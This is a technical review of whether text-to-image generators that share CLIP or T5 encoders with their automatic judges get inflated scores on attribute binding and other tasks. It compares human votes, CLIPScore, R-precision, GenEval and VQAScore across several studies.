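For each task, people compared images generated from 250 prompts. They could say that both images, neither, or only one matched the prompt. The table counts only votes for a single image. In every cell, the CLIP-conditioned generator comes first and the T5-conditioned one second.

| Task | Pixel: human votes | Pixel: CLIPScore | Latent: human votes | Latent: CLIPScore |
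|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute binding | 24 / 117 | 0.90 / 0.98 | 14 / 140 | 0.89 / 0.99 |
| Colour | 29 / 42 | 0.89 / 0.91 | 27 / 69 | 0.85 / 0.80 |
| Counting | 41 / 69 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 11 / 140 | 0.76 / 0.80 |
| Shape | 30 / 7 | 0.86 / 0.82 | 25 / 48 | 0.76 / 0.86 |
| Spatial relations | 19 / 72 | 0.76 / 0.78 | 21 / 73 | 0.75 / 0.83 |

On attribute binding, T5 received 83% of these votes among the pixel models and 91% among the latent models. T5 also had the higher CLIPScore in both pairs, by 0.08 and 0.10, a larger lead than on any other task except shape among the latent models. This is strong evidence against the claim that CLIPScore hides T5's advantage on binding prompts. If a shared encoder raises the CLIP generators' scores, the effect was too small here to put them ahead of T5.

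CLIPScore reversed the human order in only two of the ten comparisons, on counting for the pixel models and on colour for the latent models. Both reversals favour the generator with CLIP, but they are weak evidence of bias. People preferred T5 in nine of the ten comparisons, so almost any mistake would have favoured CLIP. Always choosing T5 would have matched the human order nine times, once more than CLIPScore did.

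### How a judge could get the order right and still miss swapped colours

An average score can rank two generators correctly even if the judge ignores binding altogether. Suppose a judge gives 1.00 to any image that shows both requested objects and 0.80 to any image that lacks one, whatever their colours. If the CLIP generator shows both objects in half of its images and the T5 generator does so in 90%, the averages are

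CLIP: 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.90

T5: 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.98

These invented rates exactly reproduce the pixel models' CLIPScores on binding, even though the judge never detects a swapped colour. The human votes don't rule this out, because people also reject an image when an object is missing. The example is realistic, since colour leakage barely changed CLIPScore in tests by Trusca and colleagues. The judge's miss rate for each generator therefore can't be determined from the averages.

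Rambhatla and Misra also have each generator choose between captions without a separate judge. Their method adds noise to a real image, has the generator remove it under each possible caption, and picks the caption that gives the image the highest estimated likelihood. On binding, where random guessing scores 50%, the pixel models scored 50.4% with CLIP and 53.3% with T5, and the latent models scored 51.0% with CLIP and 54.1% with T5. The T5 version scored higher in both cases, but all four generators were close to chance.

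A three-point difference is hard to reconcile with a human vote of 117 to 24. The method may be a poor measure of what a generator can do, or the voters may have been responding largely to missing objects and other errors on binding prompts. T5 had a clearer lead on Winoground's text score, with 28.25% against 17.00% among the pixel models and 29.00% against 22.75% among the latent ones. Because these tests use real images and no CLIP judge, they support a genuine advantage for the T5 generators, though a modest one on binding.

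### Other judges, and what differs besides the encoder

The same experiment included VPEval and LLMScore, two judges that combine language models with other vision models. VPEval scored the T5 model higher on binding in both pairs. LLMScore scored it higher in the pixel pair (8.2 against 6.6) but slightly lower in the latent pair (9.1 against 9.2). Over all ten comparisons, VPEval matched the human order five times, LLMScore seven times and CLIPScore eight times. In the worst case, VPEval gave the latent CLIP model 64.7 for counting and the T5 model 18.9, although people favoured T5 by 140 votes to 11. These judges are so unreliable that a small effect of CLIPScore's shared encoder would be hard to isolate.

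VPEval and LLMScore help explain CLIPScore's two reversals. Among the latent models, VPEval also ranked the CLIP-conditioned model ahead on colour, as CLIPScore did, so that reversal may have little to do with a shared encoder. On counting among the pixel models, VPEval and LLMScore both matched the human ranking. Saharia and colleagues had already listed counting as a weakness of CLIP, and that weakness would explain the reversal even if the generator and judge shared no encoder.

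MID, another judge that computes its score from CLIP features, scored the CLIP generator higher on binding in both pairs. A strong same-encoder advantage could explain this, but MID's binding values reach hundreds of trillions, so a numerical problem is at least as likely.

Rambhatla and Misra don't say which CLIP version produced the CLIPScores in these comparisons. The two generators conditioned on CLIP use text encoders with different weights, ViT-L/14 and OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, so the scoring model can share weights with at most one of them. If the scoring model was the default ViT-B/32, it shares weights with neither, and these comparisons don't test the effect of shared weights.

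The generators in each pair also differ in more than their text encoder. The two pixel models had the same training data and number of steps, but the T5 model was almost twice as large. The CLIP model's DALL-E 2 architecture might also have hurt binding, since Ramesh and colleagues found that unCLIP, the original design, was worse at it than GLIDE. Among the latent models, the CLIP version was trained on a public dataset of five billion images and the T5 version on Meta's internal data, and the two produced images at different resolutions. These differences may explain some of T5's large lead.

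The paper's discussion also seems to contradict its published task results, which are a better guide. The discussion states that, among the latent models, every metric except the paper's own had a negative rank correlation with human ratings. But CLIPScore matched the human order on four of five tasks, and the ten latent scores in the table have a rank correlation of about 0.4 with the ten vote counts.

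### Removing one encoder from the same generator

A generator that uses both CLIP and T5 allows a better-matched test, because researchers can switch off one encoder and leave the image network unchanged. In *eDiff-I*, Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022) set either the CLIP or the T5 text embeddings of an Nvidia generator to zero and compared CLIP scores and FID over a range of guidance weights. The two encoders performed similarly on MS-COCO, as they had in Imagen. T5 did better on Visual Genome, where the captions were much longer. Using both encoders worked best on both datasets.

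T5 can thus get a higher CLIP-based score when the captions are detailed enough. This supports the simpler explanation of Imagen's tie, that short MS-COCO captions don't reveal much difference between the encoders. But eDiff-I's averages don't separate binding errors from other mistakes.

Esser and colleagues ran a similar test on Stable Diffusion 3, this time with human raters. They had randomly dropped each of the three text encoders during training, so the model could also work without T5. Images made without T5 won 46% of comparisons on following the prompt and 50% on visual quality, where 50% means no difference, but only 38% on rendering written text. Removing T5 did little harm overall, far less than the votes in Meta's comparison might suggest. But the version without T5 still had two CLIP encoders, and the test covered prompts of many kinds, so it can't show how much T5 helps with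 two coloured objects.

### GenEval scores for colour attribution

GenEval locates objects with a detector and identifies their colours with CLIP. Esser and colleagues' comparison includes generators conditioned on CLIP, on T5 and on both.

| Generator | Text encoder | Two objects present | Colour attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 38% | 6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | CLIP | 51% | 17% |
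| Stable Diffusion XL | CLIP | 74% | 23% |
| PixArt-α | T5 | 50% | 7% |
| DeepFloyd IF-XL | T5 | 74% | 35% |

The most useful comparison is between DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion XL. They produce two requested objects equally often, but DeepFloyd gets the colours right on 35% of the colour prompts and Stable Diffusion XL on 23%. Missing objects probably explain little of this gap, although the two columns use different prompts. T5 doesn't guarantee better colour attribution, however. PixArt-α uses T5 and produces two objects about as often as Stable Diffusion 2.1, but its colour attribution score is ten points lower and barely above that of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

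Training captions can matter as much as the choice of encoder. Captions from the web often leave out the colours and positions of objects, so they give a generator few examples of how these words match parts of an image. When Esser and colleagues replaced half of their training captions with detailed ones written by a model and kept the same text encoders, the colour attribution score rose from about 12% to about 25%. A difference of this size between a CLIP generator and a T5 generator could therefore come entirely from their captions.

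### When a generator has T5 but still fails at binding

Hemmat, Vali Sanian and colleagues (2026) argue in *ORCA* that T5 preserves the structure of a prompt but that ordinary training doesn't teach the image network to use it. They trained small generators from scratch on MS-COCO, each using both CLIP ViT-L/14 and T5-XL. After 150,000 training steps, a generator with 458 million parameters succeeded on only 2.3% of GenEval's colour-attribution prompts. It produced two objects in only 3.8% of cases on that test, so most failures were probably not binding errors.

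Their method, also called ORCA, adds a second training signal. It starts with a difference between the two text embeddings:

Δ = W · z_T5 − z_CLIP

The learned matrix W converts the T5 embedding into a vector of the same length as the CLIP embedding. A small network uses Δ to select 64 directions in the image network's internal states. Training then pushes the states along those directions towards a compressed description of the real training image, which comes from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. If h is an internal state, K(Δ) holds the selected directions and z(x) is the description of image x, the added loss is

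‖z(x) − K(Δ)ᵀh‖²

The generator needs these extra components only during training, so producing an image takes no longer than before. With ORCA, colour attribution rose from 2.3% to 6.8% at the same number of steps, and it reached 9.0% after 200,000 steps. Both models had the same text encoders, so the result supports the view that a generator can fail to use information it already receives. Zarei and colleagues' gain from a linear projection on PixArt-α also supports this view.

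Hemmat and colleagues introduce Δ as the part of T5 that CLIP can't express linearly, but later describe it more cautiously as a learned difference. Their method doesn't guarantee the first description, because W is trained to reduce the added loss and may not remove everything CLIP already contains. To isolate what CLIP lacks, one would predict the T5 embedding from the CLIP embedding with the best linear map and keep the remainder.

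An experiment with other inputs partly supports using the difference, Δ. The generator's FID, where lower is better, was 17.32 with Δ, 19.37 with T5 alone and 20.03 with CLIP alone. Giving the small network both embeddings side by side produced the worst score, 22.44, even though its first layer could have computed Δ from them. Δ may therefore help by making the useful signal easier to learn. However, FID doesn't measure binding, and the researchers trained each version only once. Two runs with the same nominal settings differed by 0.56.

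A test of how many directions to select is more informative about the judges. The CLIP scores come from ViT-L/14, the same version that supplies the generator's CLIP text encoder.

| Directions | GenEval, overall | Colour attribution | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.242 | 3.8% | 0.1076 |
| 32 | 0.263 | 6.8% | 0.1063 |
| 64 | 0.272 | 6.8% | 0.1042 |
| 128 | 0.279 | 4.8% | 0.1045 |

As the number of directions increased, the overall GenEval score rose while the CLIP score fell slightly. Hemmat and colleagues cite this kind of insensitivity as a known weakness of scores that measure overall similarity. But even a good judge would have measured little change in binding. Between 16 and 64 directions, the share of correct images on colour prompts rose by three percentage points. If each additional correct image had a CLIP score 0.03 higher than before, the average on those prompts would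 rise by only 0.0009.

All of these generators use both T5 and CLIP, so the comparison cannot show whether the judge is weak because of the shared encoder or weak on images from any generator.

### CLIP and T5 generators can fail in different ways

Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, looked for ordinary prompts that make generators fail. Their system starts with a phrase such as "A photo of a cat" and has a language model propose words to add. It favours words that lead a group of image classifiers to judge that the cat is missing from the image. People then check the results. A search succeeds if at least 10% of the images from the final prompt are failures.

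According to the human checks, 59.8% of searches succeeded on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses CLIP, and 52.1% on DeepFloyd, which uses T5-XXL. The prompts from successful searches failed in 67.5% of Stable Diffusion images and 60.4% of DeepFloyd images. T5 seems to help only moderately. These totals mostly reflect missing objects, because the search was designed to find them.

The researchers also sorted the failures by type. DeepFloyd was more robust when a prompt combined several objects or required the right relation between a noun and an adjective, the type closest to binding. It also handled numbers better, though still unreliably. Liu and colleagues attribute some failures to the text encoder and others to the image network, which may be unable to draw something even if the encoder represents it well.

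When a prompt describes an action, a judge may have to choose between an attractive image and one that includes all the main objects. Stable Diffusion 2.1 usually produced good images for "A photo of a cat and fish", but when "fighting" replaced "and", 97% of the images had no cat. For prompts like this, generators that use CLIP tended to produce attractive images without the main object. DeepFloyd included all the main objects in about a third of its images, but they often looked strange or distorted.

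A CLIP judge may detect a missing cat more easily than a distorted one. If so, it would penalize the CLIP generator's failures more, even if the shared encoder also caused it to miss some of that generator's binding errors. The two effects could cancel out in an average score.

None of the comparisons described here is the full crossed test of two generators and two judges. Imagen's ablation has no judge scores for the DrawBench images, and Meta's experiment has several judges but only average scores. The search for failures has human checks of individual images but no CLIPScores for them.

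### CLIP in the training data of a T5 generator

A T5 generator chosen for that test may still have been trained on data filtered with CLIP. Saharia and colleagues trained Imagen on about 460 million image-caption pairs from internal datasets and about 400 million from LAION-400M. The creators of LAION-400M kept only pairs whose CLIP image and caption vectors were similar enough, so nearly half of Imagen's training pairs had passed a CLIP filter.

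Such a filter could pass on CLIP's weaknesses to the generator. If the caption for a photograph of a red cube and a blue sphere has the colours reversed, CLIP may score it almost as highly as the correct caption. The filter would then keep the pair, and the generator would learn from a false description. The filter might also discard accurate captions that CLIP handles badly, such as long descriptions of how several objects are arranged, leaving the T5 generator with fewer examples that could teach it to use T5's information.

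How much this affects binding is unclear. Reversed colours are probably rare in web captions, and many captions don't mention two coloured objects. Filtering also removes captions unrelated to their images, which should help a generator learn.

The effect of CLIP filtering on a comparison depends on which generators share the filtered data. If a CLIP generator and a T5 generator are trained on the same pairs, filtering can't by itself explain a difference between them, but it could make their errors more alike. A CLIP judge might then miss both generators' errors at similar rates, and evaluators could wrongly conclude that CLIP's influence doesn't matter. Retraining both on pairs selected without CLIP would show whether the filter had hidden a difference.

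## When a shared or optimized CLIP model raises scores without better images

A generator that shares an encoder with the model judging it can gain an advantage that distorts rankings, even when binding errors are not involved. The clearest early examples come from generators older than Stable Diffusion, whose images scored higher than real photographs.

### Generators that outscored photographs

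Before diffusion models, most text-to-image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. *AttnGAN* (2017) proposed grading such images with R-precision. For each generated image, the evaluator mixes the caption it was generated from with 99 randomly chosen mismatched captions, then ranks all 100 by their cosine similarity to the image. R-precision is the share of images whose own caption ranks first, so guessing would score 1%.

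The vectors came from DAMSM (Deep Attentional Multimodal Similarity Model), an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on real images and their captions. The generators also relied on DAMSM, which *Object-driven Text-to-Image Synthesis via Adversarial Training* (2019) describes as a source of both word features and a training loss. These generators therefore took their text vectors from DAMSM, were trained to make images that DAMSM matched to their captions, and were then scored with DAMSM.

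In *TISE* (2022), Dinh, Nguyen and Hua recalculated R-precision with CLIP in place of DAMSM, using captions from MS-COCO. Forty people also rated images from each source for how plausible and natural they looked.

| Images | R-precision with DAMSM | R-precision with CLIP | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM-GAN | 92.2% | 67.0% | 41.5 |
| CPGAN | 93.6% | 69.1% | 43.7 |
| AttnGAN++ | 96.4% | 72.5% | 45.0 |
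| Real photographs | 67.4% | 83.5% | 99.8 |

All three GANs scored at least 24 points higher than the photographs when DAMSM was the judge, but at least 11 points lower when CLIP was. Both judges ranked the GANs in the same order, which matched the human ratings. A shared judge can therefore rank similar generators correctly and still badly overrate all of them relative to anything outside the group.

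A shared object detector can inflate scores too. Dinh and colleagues noticed that CPGAN's implementation used YOLO-v3, the same detector that a popular measure uses to check whether the requested objects appear in an image. CPGAN scored higher than real photographs on that measure, 84.6% to 80.8%, but lower with a different detector, 83.8% to 91.2%.

### Sharing the encoder and training against it

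In *Benchmark for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2021), Park, Azadi and colleagues objected that R-precision had become specific to one family of models. A generator trained without DAMSM would probably score worse even if its images were just as good, so developers had a reason to include DAMSM whether or not it improved the images. Their alternative, CLIP-R-Precision, keeps the 100 captions but ranks them with a CLIP model fine-tuned on the relevant dataset. None of the generators they tested was trained with CLIP.

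They tested three GANs on captions of birds and flowers. Some captions used adjective-noun pairs from the training data, and others used pairs missing from it, such as "purple bill". The table averages their results over all twelve test sets.

| Generator | DAMSM loss in training | R-precision with DAMSM | R-precision with CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM-GAN | Yes | 57.5% | 46.7% | 10.8 |
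| ControlGAN | Yes | 48.5% | 33.5% | 15.0 |
| DF-GAN | No | 33.2% | 31.6% | 1.6 |

On real images of birds, CLIP retrieved the right caption slightly more often than DAMSM did (26.2% against 22.1%), so a general weakness at finding captions doesn't explain CLIP's lower scores for DM-GAN and ControlGAN.

Unlike the other two GANs, DF-GAN was not trained to raise its DAMSM score, but it seems to have used the same DAMSM text encoder. *DSE-GAN* (Huang, Mao et al., 2022) lists it among the models that take their text features from AttnGAN's pretrained DAMSM encoder. DF-GAN's advantage under DAMSM was only 1.6 points. If it did use that encoder, this suggests that optimization caused most of the inflation and the shared encoder alone caused little, although three GANs with different designs are a small sample.

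The inflation was large enough to change a ranking. On all six sets of flower captions, ControlGAN scored higher than DF-GAN when evaluated with DAMSM and lower when evaluated with CLIP. The gap between them changed most on familiar shapes, where ControlGAN led by 56.1% to 41.5% with DAMSM and trailed by 33.2% to 43.5% with CLIP. On birds, ControlGAN scored higher with both.

A model that played no part in training can still judge images poorly. Park and colleagues asked people to choose between two captions for an image from DM-GAN, the one used to generate it and one with different adjectives. The judging models had to make the same choice, and random choices would agree with people about half the time.

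| Captions | DAMSM agrees with people | CLIP agrees with people | One person agrees with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, colour | 55% | 56% | 82% |
| Birds, shape | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Flowers, colour | 52% | 65% | 80% |
| Flowers, shape | 48% | 52% | 69% |

CLIP was clearly better only on the colours of flowers. Changing the judge removed a source of bias, but the new judge couldn't reliably detect whether a flower had the right petals.

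R-precision is also a poor test of binding, whichever model computes it, because 99 captions drawn at random will almost never include the original caption with its colours exchanged. An image of a blue cube and a red sphere counts as correct for "a red cube and a blue sphere" as long as it matches that caption better than it matches captions about trains and kitchens.

### Two diffusion models that trade places

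Stable Diffusion's designers did not train it to raise a CLIP score, so any advantage it has with a CLIP judge needs another explanation. Rambhatla and Misra compared two latent diffusion models, one conditioned on OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and the other on OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. They scored both models with each CLIP version, using prompts from DrawBench, Winoground and MS-COCO. On all three prompt sets, each CLIP version gave the higher score to the model conditioned on it.

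A simple model shows why such a reversal is informative. Let q_L and q_H be the true quality of the two generators, and let a be the bonus that a generator receives from a judge with the same text encoder. If nothing else affects the scores, the generator conditioned on ViT-L/14 leads by

q_L − q_H + a with the ViT-L/14 judge

q_L − q_H − a with the ViT-H/14 judge

These leads can have opposite signs only if a is larger than the difference in quality. A strict or lenient judge can't cause the reversal, because strictness affects both generators equally. But the model leaves out other reasons the two judges might have different preferences. If ViT-L/14 favoured the style of one generator's images, the result would look the same.

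Rambhatla and Misra also compare the generators on Winoground prompts using MID, a score calculated from CLIP features. This comparison adds a judge, ViT-B/32, whose text encoder neither generator uses.

| Generator's text encoder | MID with ViT-B/32 | MID with ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.77 | 25.70 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 29.25 | 23.53 |

An arrow in the paper marks lower values of MID as better, but its discussion treats higher values as better, and only the second reading fits the claim that each judge favours its own encoder. (By that reading, MID would also put the generators with T5 ahead on attribute binding, whereas the arrow would put those with CLIP ahead.)

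Read this way, the generator conditioned on ViT-L/14 trails by 1.48 when ViT-B/32 computes the score and leads by 2.17 when ViT-L/14 does. If the two columns were on the same scale, the bonus a would be 3.65. However, the scales may well differ, and the paper gives no margin of error.

### Residual information or shared training data

Rambhatla and Misra suspect that an image keeps some "residual information" from the text encoder that conditioned it, and that a judge with the same encoder scores the image higher for it. They don't say what this information might be, but it could be how strongly the encoder represents each part of the prompt. If it represents "cube" strongly and "small" weakly, the generator may draw a prominent cube of the wrong size. A judge with the same encoder may also give the size little weight, because the image matches the encoder's representation of the prompt better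 than it matches the prompt itself.

Shared training data could produce a similar bias. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 were trained on different datasets, and each may give higher scores to images that reflect the captions it was trained on.

The ViT-B/32 column helps to separate these explanations. Assuming it is OpenAI's version, ViT-B/32 was trained on the same data as ViT-L/14 but has different weights. If the training data were responsible, ViT-B/32 should also be biased towards the generator conditioned on ViT-L/14, but it ranked that generator second. This favours the shared weights as the explanation, though not decisively, since ViT-B/32 could have this bias and still rank that generator second if the other generator's images were much better.

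The generator that shares the ViT-H/14 judge's encoder may have produced better images. On GenEval, Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses an OpenCLIP ViT-H text encoder, did better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 at producing two objects and at colouring them correctly. If the two generators in the reversal differ in the same way, the ViT-H/14 and ViT-B/32 judges both ranked them correctly, and it is the ViT-L/14 judge's ranking that needs explaining. The ViT-H/14 judge's preference for the generator that shares its encoder would then not be evidence of bias.

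The generators' training images can't easily explain the reversal. Stable Diffusion 1 was trained on LAION-2B, and Rambhatla and Misra describe the training set of their ViT-H/14 generator as a public dataset of five billion images, which sounds like LAION's larger collection. The ViT-H/14 judge was also trained on LAION-2B, so it would share data with both generators.

Rambhatla and Misra compare their finding to the bias that Park and colleagues identified, but the causes differ. DM-GAN and ControlGAN were trained to raise the judge's score, whereas a latent diffusion model only receives the encoder's output. If the reversal comes from the shared encoder, it is evidence that sharing can matter without optimization. DF-GAN's small advantage gave little reason to expect this. The reversal doesn't show that the favoured images contain binding errors, because the comparison uses average scores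 on mixed prompts.

### Stable Diffusion above real photographs

In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, a Google Research study of captions, Segalis, Valevski and colleagues (2023) used Dinh and colleagues' published code to grade Stable Diffusion 1.4 on MS-COCO. The model's R-precision was 92.8%, compared with 83.5% for real photographs, which looks like the old problem with GANs. Segalis and colleagues attribute the result to the use of CLIP in both the generator and the metric.

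A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve sharing, is that a photograph contains many things its caption leaves out. A picture of a man on a motorcycle may also show a street, shops and a dog, so it may partly match some of the other 99 captions. An image generated from "a man riding a motorcycle" tends to show little else, which makes its caption easier to find. A generator that uses T5 could beat the photographs for the same reason. Scoring one with the same code would show how much of the nine-point lead depends on CLIP, but Segalis and colleagues tested only versions of Stable Diffusion. The main text of *TISE* doesn't specify the CLIP version behind the metric, so the judge and the generator may not even share weights.

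Another of their experiments, designed to test whether better captions would improve Stable Diffusion, is also relevant here. They fine-tuned the model on 10 million images, with either the original web captions or detailed captions written by a model. They trained only the image network in some runs, only the CLIP text encoder in others, and both in the rest. Training the text encoder moves its weights away from those of any CLIP judge, so it should lower the score if sharing identical weights had raised it.

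| Part trained | R-precision, original captions | R-precision, new captions |
|---|---|---|
| Image network | 91.9% | 92.8% |
| CLIP text encoder | 91.3% | 92.5% |
| Both | 91.3% | 93.8% |

Training the text encoder alone gave slightly lower scores than training the image network alone, by 0.5 points with the original captions and 0.3 with the new ones. The difference is in the expected direction but tiny compared with the nine-point lead over photographs. Fine-tuning may have changed the encoder too little to remove a bonus, so the result is only weak evidence against Segalis and colleagues' explanation.

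R-precision was already near its maximum, so it could rise only slightly, even though human ratings improved much more. Raters accepted only images that strictly followed the prompt and had no major deformities. For MS-COCO captions, they accepted 29.3% of the original model's images and 48.1% after training on the new captions, while R-precision rose from 92.8% to 93.8%. However, the model in the human test had been trained for longer than the one scored automatically. After training on the original captions instead, acceptance rose slightly, to 33.4%, while R-precision fell to 91.3%.

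### Steering images towards a higher score

Developers can also use a judge's score while an image is being made. In CLIP guidance, which OpenAI tried with GLIDE, a CLIP model compares the unfinished image with the prompt at each denoising step, and the sampler shifts the image in the direction that raises their similarity. In simplified form, the shift is

s · ∇ₓ (v(x) · u)

where x is the unfinished image, v(x) its CLIP vector, u the vector of the prompt and s the strength of the guidance. The gradient ∇ₓ gives the change to the pixels that raises the similarity fastest. Nothing restricts that change to pixels that matter to a person. GLIDE's developers warned that a high CLIP score under CLIP guidance may mean that the sampler has found images that exploit the judge, in the way that adversarial examples fool a classifier.

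GLIDE has its own text encoder, so this problem can arise even when the generator doesn't take its prompt vectors from CLIP. It could arise just as easily with a T5 generator steered by CLIP. Evaluators could compare CLIP and T5 generators fairly in this respect as long as neither had been steered or trained with the judge.

Many developers now optimize for predicted human preferences. Two popular scorers, PickScore and HPSv2, are trained on people's choices between images. Both are fine-tuned from OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, whose text encoder conditions Stable Diffusion 2. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the overlap is partial, and it also changes what the score measures. When a prompt asks for a red cube, people may prefer an attractive blue cube to a dull red one, and a scorer trained on their choices can learn to favour attractive images without learning to check the colour.

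### Choosing the best of eight images

The simplest way to optimize for a judge is to generate several images and keep the one with the highest score. The generator itself doesn't change. Suppose that 30% of its images for a prompt have the colours on the right objects, and that each image is an independent attempt. With a perfect judge, the best of eight images is correct whenever at least one of them is:

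1 − (1 − 0.3)⁸ = 94%

If the judge cannot detect binding, the chosen image is correct 30% of the time, the same as a random pick, but its score is still higher on average. If the scores of the eight images follow a normal distribution, the highest is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. With a hypothetical standard deviation of 0.05, the average CLIPScore would rise by 0.07 while the share of correct images stayed at 30%. That increase is larger than most differences in CLIPScore between competing generators, and anyone who grades the chosen images with the same judge will report it as an improvement.

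Real judges fall between these extremes. The next table models the scores of correct and faulty images as normal distributions with the same spread but different averages. A judge's accuracy is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct image above a randomly chosen faulty one.

| Judge's accuracy | Best of eight is correct | Where the accuracy comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | Invented |
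| 50% | 30% | Blind judge |
| 55% | 36% | CLIP ViT-L/14 on attribute binding, Rambhatla and Misra |
| 63% | 45% | CLIPScore on photographs, Trusca and colleagues |
| 91% | 82% | EPViT on photographs, Trusca and colleagues |
| 100% | 94% | Perfect judge |

On these figures, a CLIP judge raises the share of correct images by 6 to 15 points, and EPViT, a judge trained to recognize attributes, raises it by 52. The accuracies come from tests in which the judge chose between captions for one image. Choosing between images for one prompt is probably harder for CLIP, as its Winoground scores suggest, so its real gain may be smaller. EPViT's real gain may also be smaller, because its test photographs came from the same collection as its training data.

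The 40% row shows the effect of a severe correlated blind spot. If a shared encoder made the judge score images higher when their colours were the wrong way round, choosing the best of eight images from one generator would lower the share of correct images from 30% to 20%, and choosing from more images would lower it further. A same-encoder bonus that added the same amount to the score of every image from a CLIP generator would not change which of the eight the judge picked, because all eight would receive it. It would, however, distort comparisons between generators.

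The calculation overestimates how often eight attempts contain a correct image, because some prompts are easy and others nearly hopeless, so failures cluster. In Segalis and colleagues' study, human raters accepted 29.3% of the original model's images for MS-COCO captions, with four images per caption. If the attempts were independent, at least one of the four would be acceptable for 75% of captions, but the actual figure was 53.5%. On DrawBench, it was 33.1%, compared with the 49% expected under independence.

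Fitting a beta distribution (a common model of rates that vary from case to case) to the two MS-COCO figures suggests that about 64% of captions would have an acceptable image among eight. The simple formula gives 94%. These ratings cover every kind of mistake, and binding errors may cluster more or less than the rest. Even so, a perfect judge would improve results much less than the formula predicts, and the difference between a good reward and a poor one would also be smaller.

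Rewards based on CLIP should therefore improve binding less than rewards that check each object's attributes, but this is a prediction from the judges' accuracy, not a measured gain. PickScore and HPSv2 could judge binding more accurately than CLIP if the people whose choices trained them often rejected swapped colours. Choosing the best of eight images could also test directly whether sharing the encoder matters. An evaluator would use PickScore to choose from Stable Diffusion 2's images and, separately, from those of a T5 generator with a similar share of correct images, then have people check the colours. If the share of correct images rose less for Stable Diffusion 2, and a reward without CLIP showed no such gap, the shared encoder would be the likely cause.

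## Judges built on other models, and the components they still share

Testing whether a shared encoder hides errors requires a second judge that doesn't contain that encoder. Several judges work very differently from CLIPScore, but many still contain parts of CLIP, T5 or another model that a generator may also use.

To compare them, suppose that a generator receives the prompt "a red cup and a blue bowl" and produces a blue cup and a red bowl. (Cups and bowls replace the cube and sphere because one of the judges, GenEval, recognizes only everyday objects.)

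### TIFA and BLIP-VQA

TIFA uses a language model to turn the prompt into questions with expected answers, such as "Is there a cup?" (yes) and "What colour is the cup?" (red), and the same two questions about the bowl. A visual question-answering (VQA) model then answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match. A good VQA model would confirm that both objects are there but give an unexpected colour for each, so the faulty image would score 2 out of 4. An image with a red cup and no bowl would get the same score, so telling a binding error from a missing object requires looking at the individual answers.

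BLIP-VQA, the binding judge from T2I-CompBench, is simpler. It splits the prompt into "a red cup" and "a blue bowl", uses a model called BLIP to estimate the probability of a "yes" answer for each phrase, and multiplies the two probabilities. If both are 0.2, the image scores 0.04. But if BLIP detects only that each object and its colour appear somewhere in the image, it may answer "yes" for both phrases even when the colours are swapped. BLIP-VQA's scores agree strongly with human ratings of colour, which suggests that this usually doesn't happen, though some of that agreement could come from images with missing objects.

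Longer prompts are harder to split into questions. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) tested TIFA and two similar methods on Winoground. For a prompt about one person talking angrily on the phone while another sat happily, one of the methods produced the question "is the someone talking angrily?" The VQA models also made mistakes. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of the questions whose correct answer was "no".

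Lin and colleagues report a group score, which counts a Winoground item only if the judge passes both the text test and the image test. TIFA's group score was between 14.5% and 16.0% with three VQA models, slightly below the 16.7% expected from random guessing. The prompt about the cup and the bowl should cause fewer problems because it splits neatly into two phrases.

### VQAScore

Lin and colleagues' own judge, VQAScore, keeps the prompt whole. It asks "Does this figure show 'a red cup and a blue bowl'?" and uses the model's probability of "Yes" as the score:

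VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question)

Any VQA model that exposes its probabilities can compute this score. Lin and colleagues got the best results from a model they trained themselves, CLIP-FlanT5. CLIP's image encoder turns the image into vectors, which enter the language model FlanT5 together with the question. Inside FlanT5's encoder, the image and the question can each change how the model represents the other. LLaVA-1.5, which uses the language model Llama-2, processes the image first, so the question can't affect the image vectors. The two models had the same training data, about 665,000 examples from public VQA datasets.

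On Winoground items that involve attributes but no advanced skills such as counting or negation, CLIP-FlanT5 had a group score of 59.4%, LLaVA-1.5 had 53.6%, and CLIPScore with ViT-L/14 had 13.0%. All three judges use a CLIP image encoder, and probably the same one. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) specifies CLIP-L-336, a higher-resolution ViT-L/14, for its CLIPScore results, and LLaVA-1.5 normally uses it too. CLIP's image encoder must therefore record much more about attributes than CLIPScore uses. However, the two VQAScore models receive a separate vector for each patch of the image, so the single image vector in CLIPScore may already have lost some of this information.

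VQAScore has a smaller advantage in ranking generated images as people do. On the prompts in *GenAI-Bench*, its pairwise accuracy against human ratings was 64.1%, compared with 56.2% for PickScore and 50.8% for CLIPScore. These prompts test many skills besides binding. Training on human preferences doesn't seem to have helped PickScore or HPSv2 much with word order or binding, since their group scores on the full Winoground dataset were 6.8% and 4.0%, below CLIPScore's 7.8%.

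FlanT5 is a version of T5 that Google trained further on more than 400 language datasets. It is related to the T5-XXL encoder in Imagen, DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion 3, although the further training changed its weights. Generators conditioned on T5 might therefore benefit from sharing a component with this judge. Lin and colleagues found that DeepFloyd was one of the best open generators by VQAScore and credited its T5 text embeddings, but DeepFloyd's relationship to the judge could also have raised its score.

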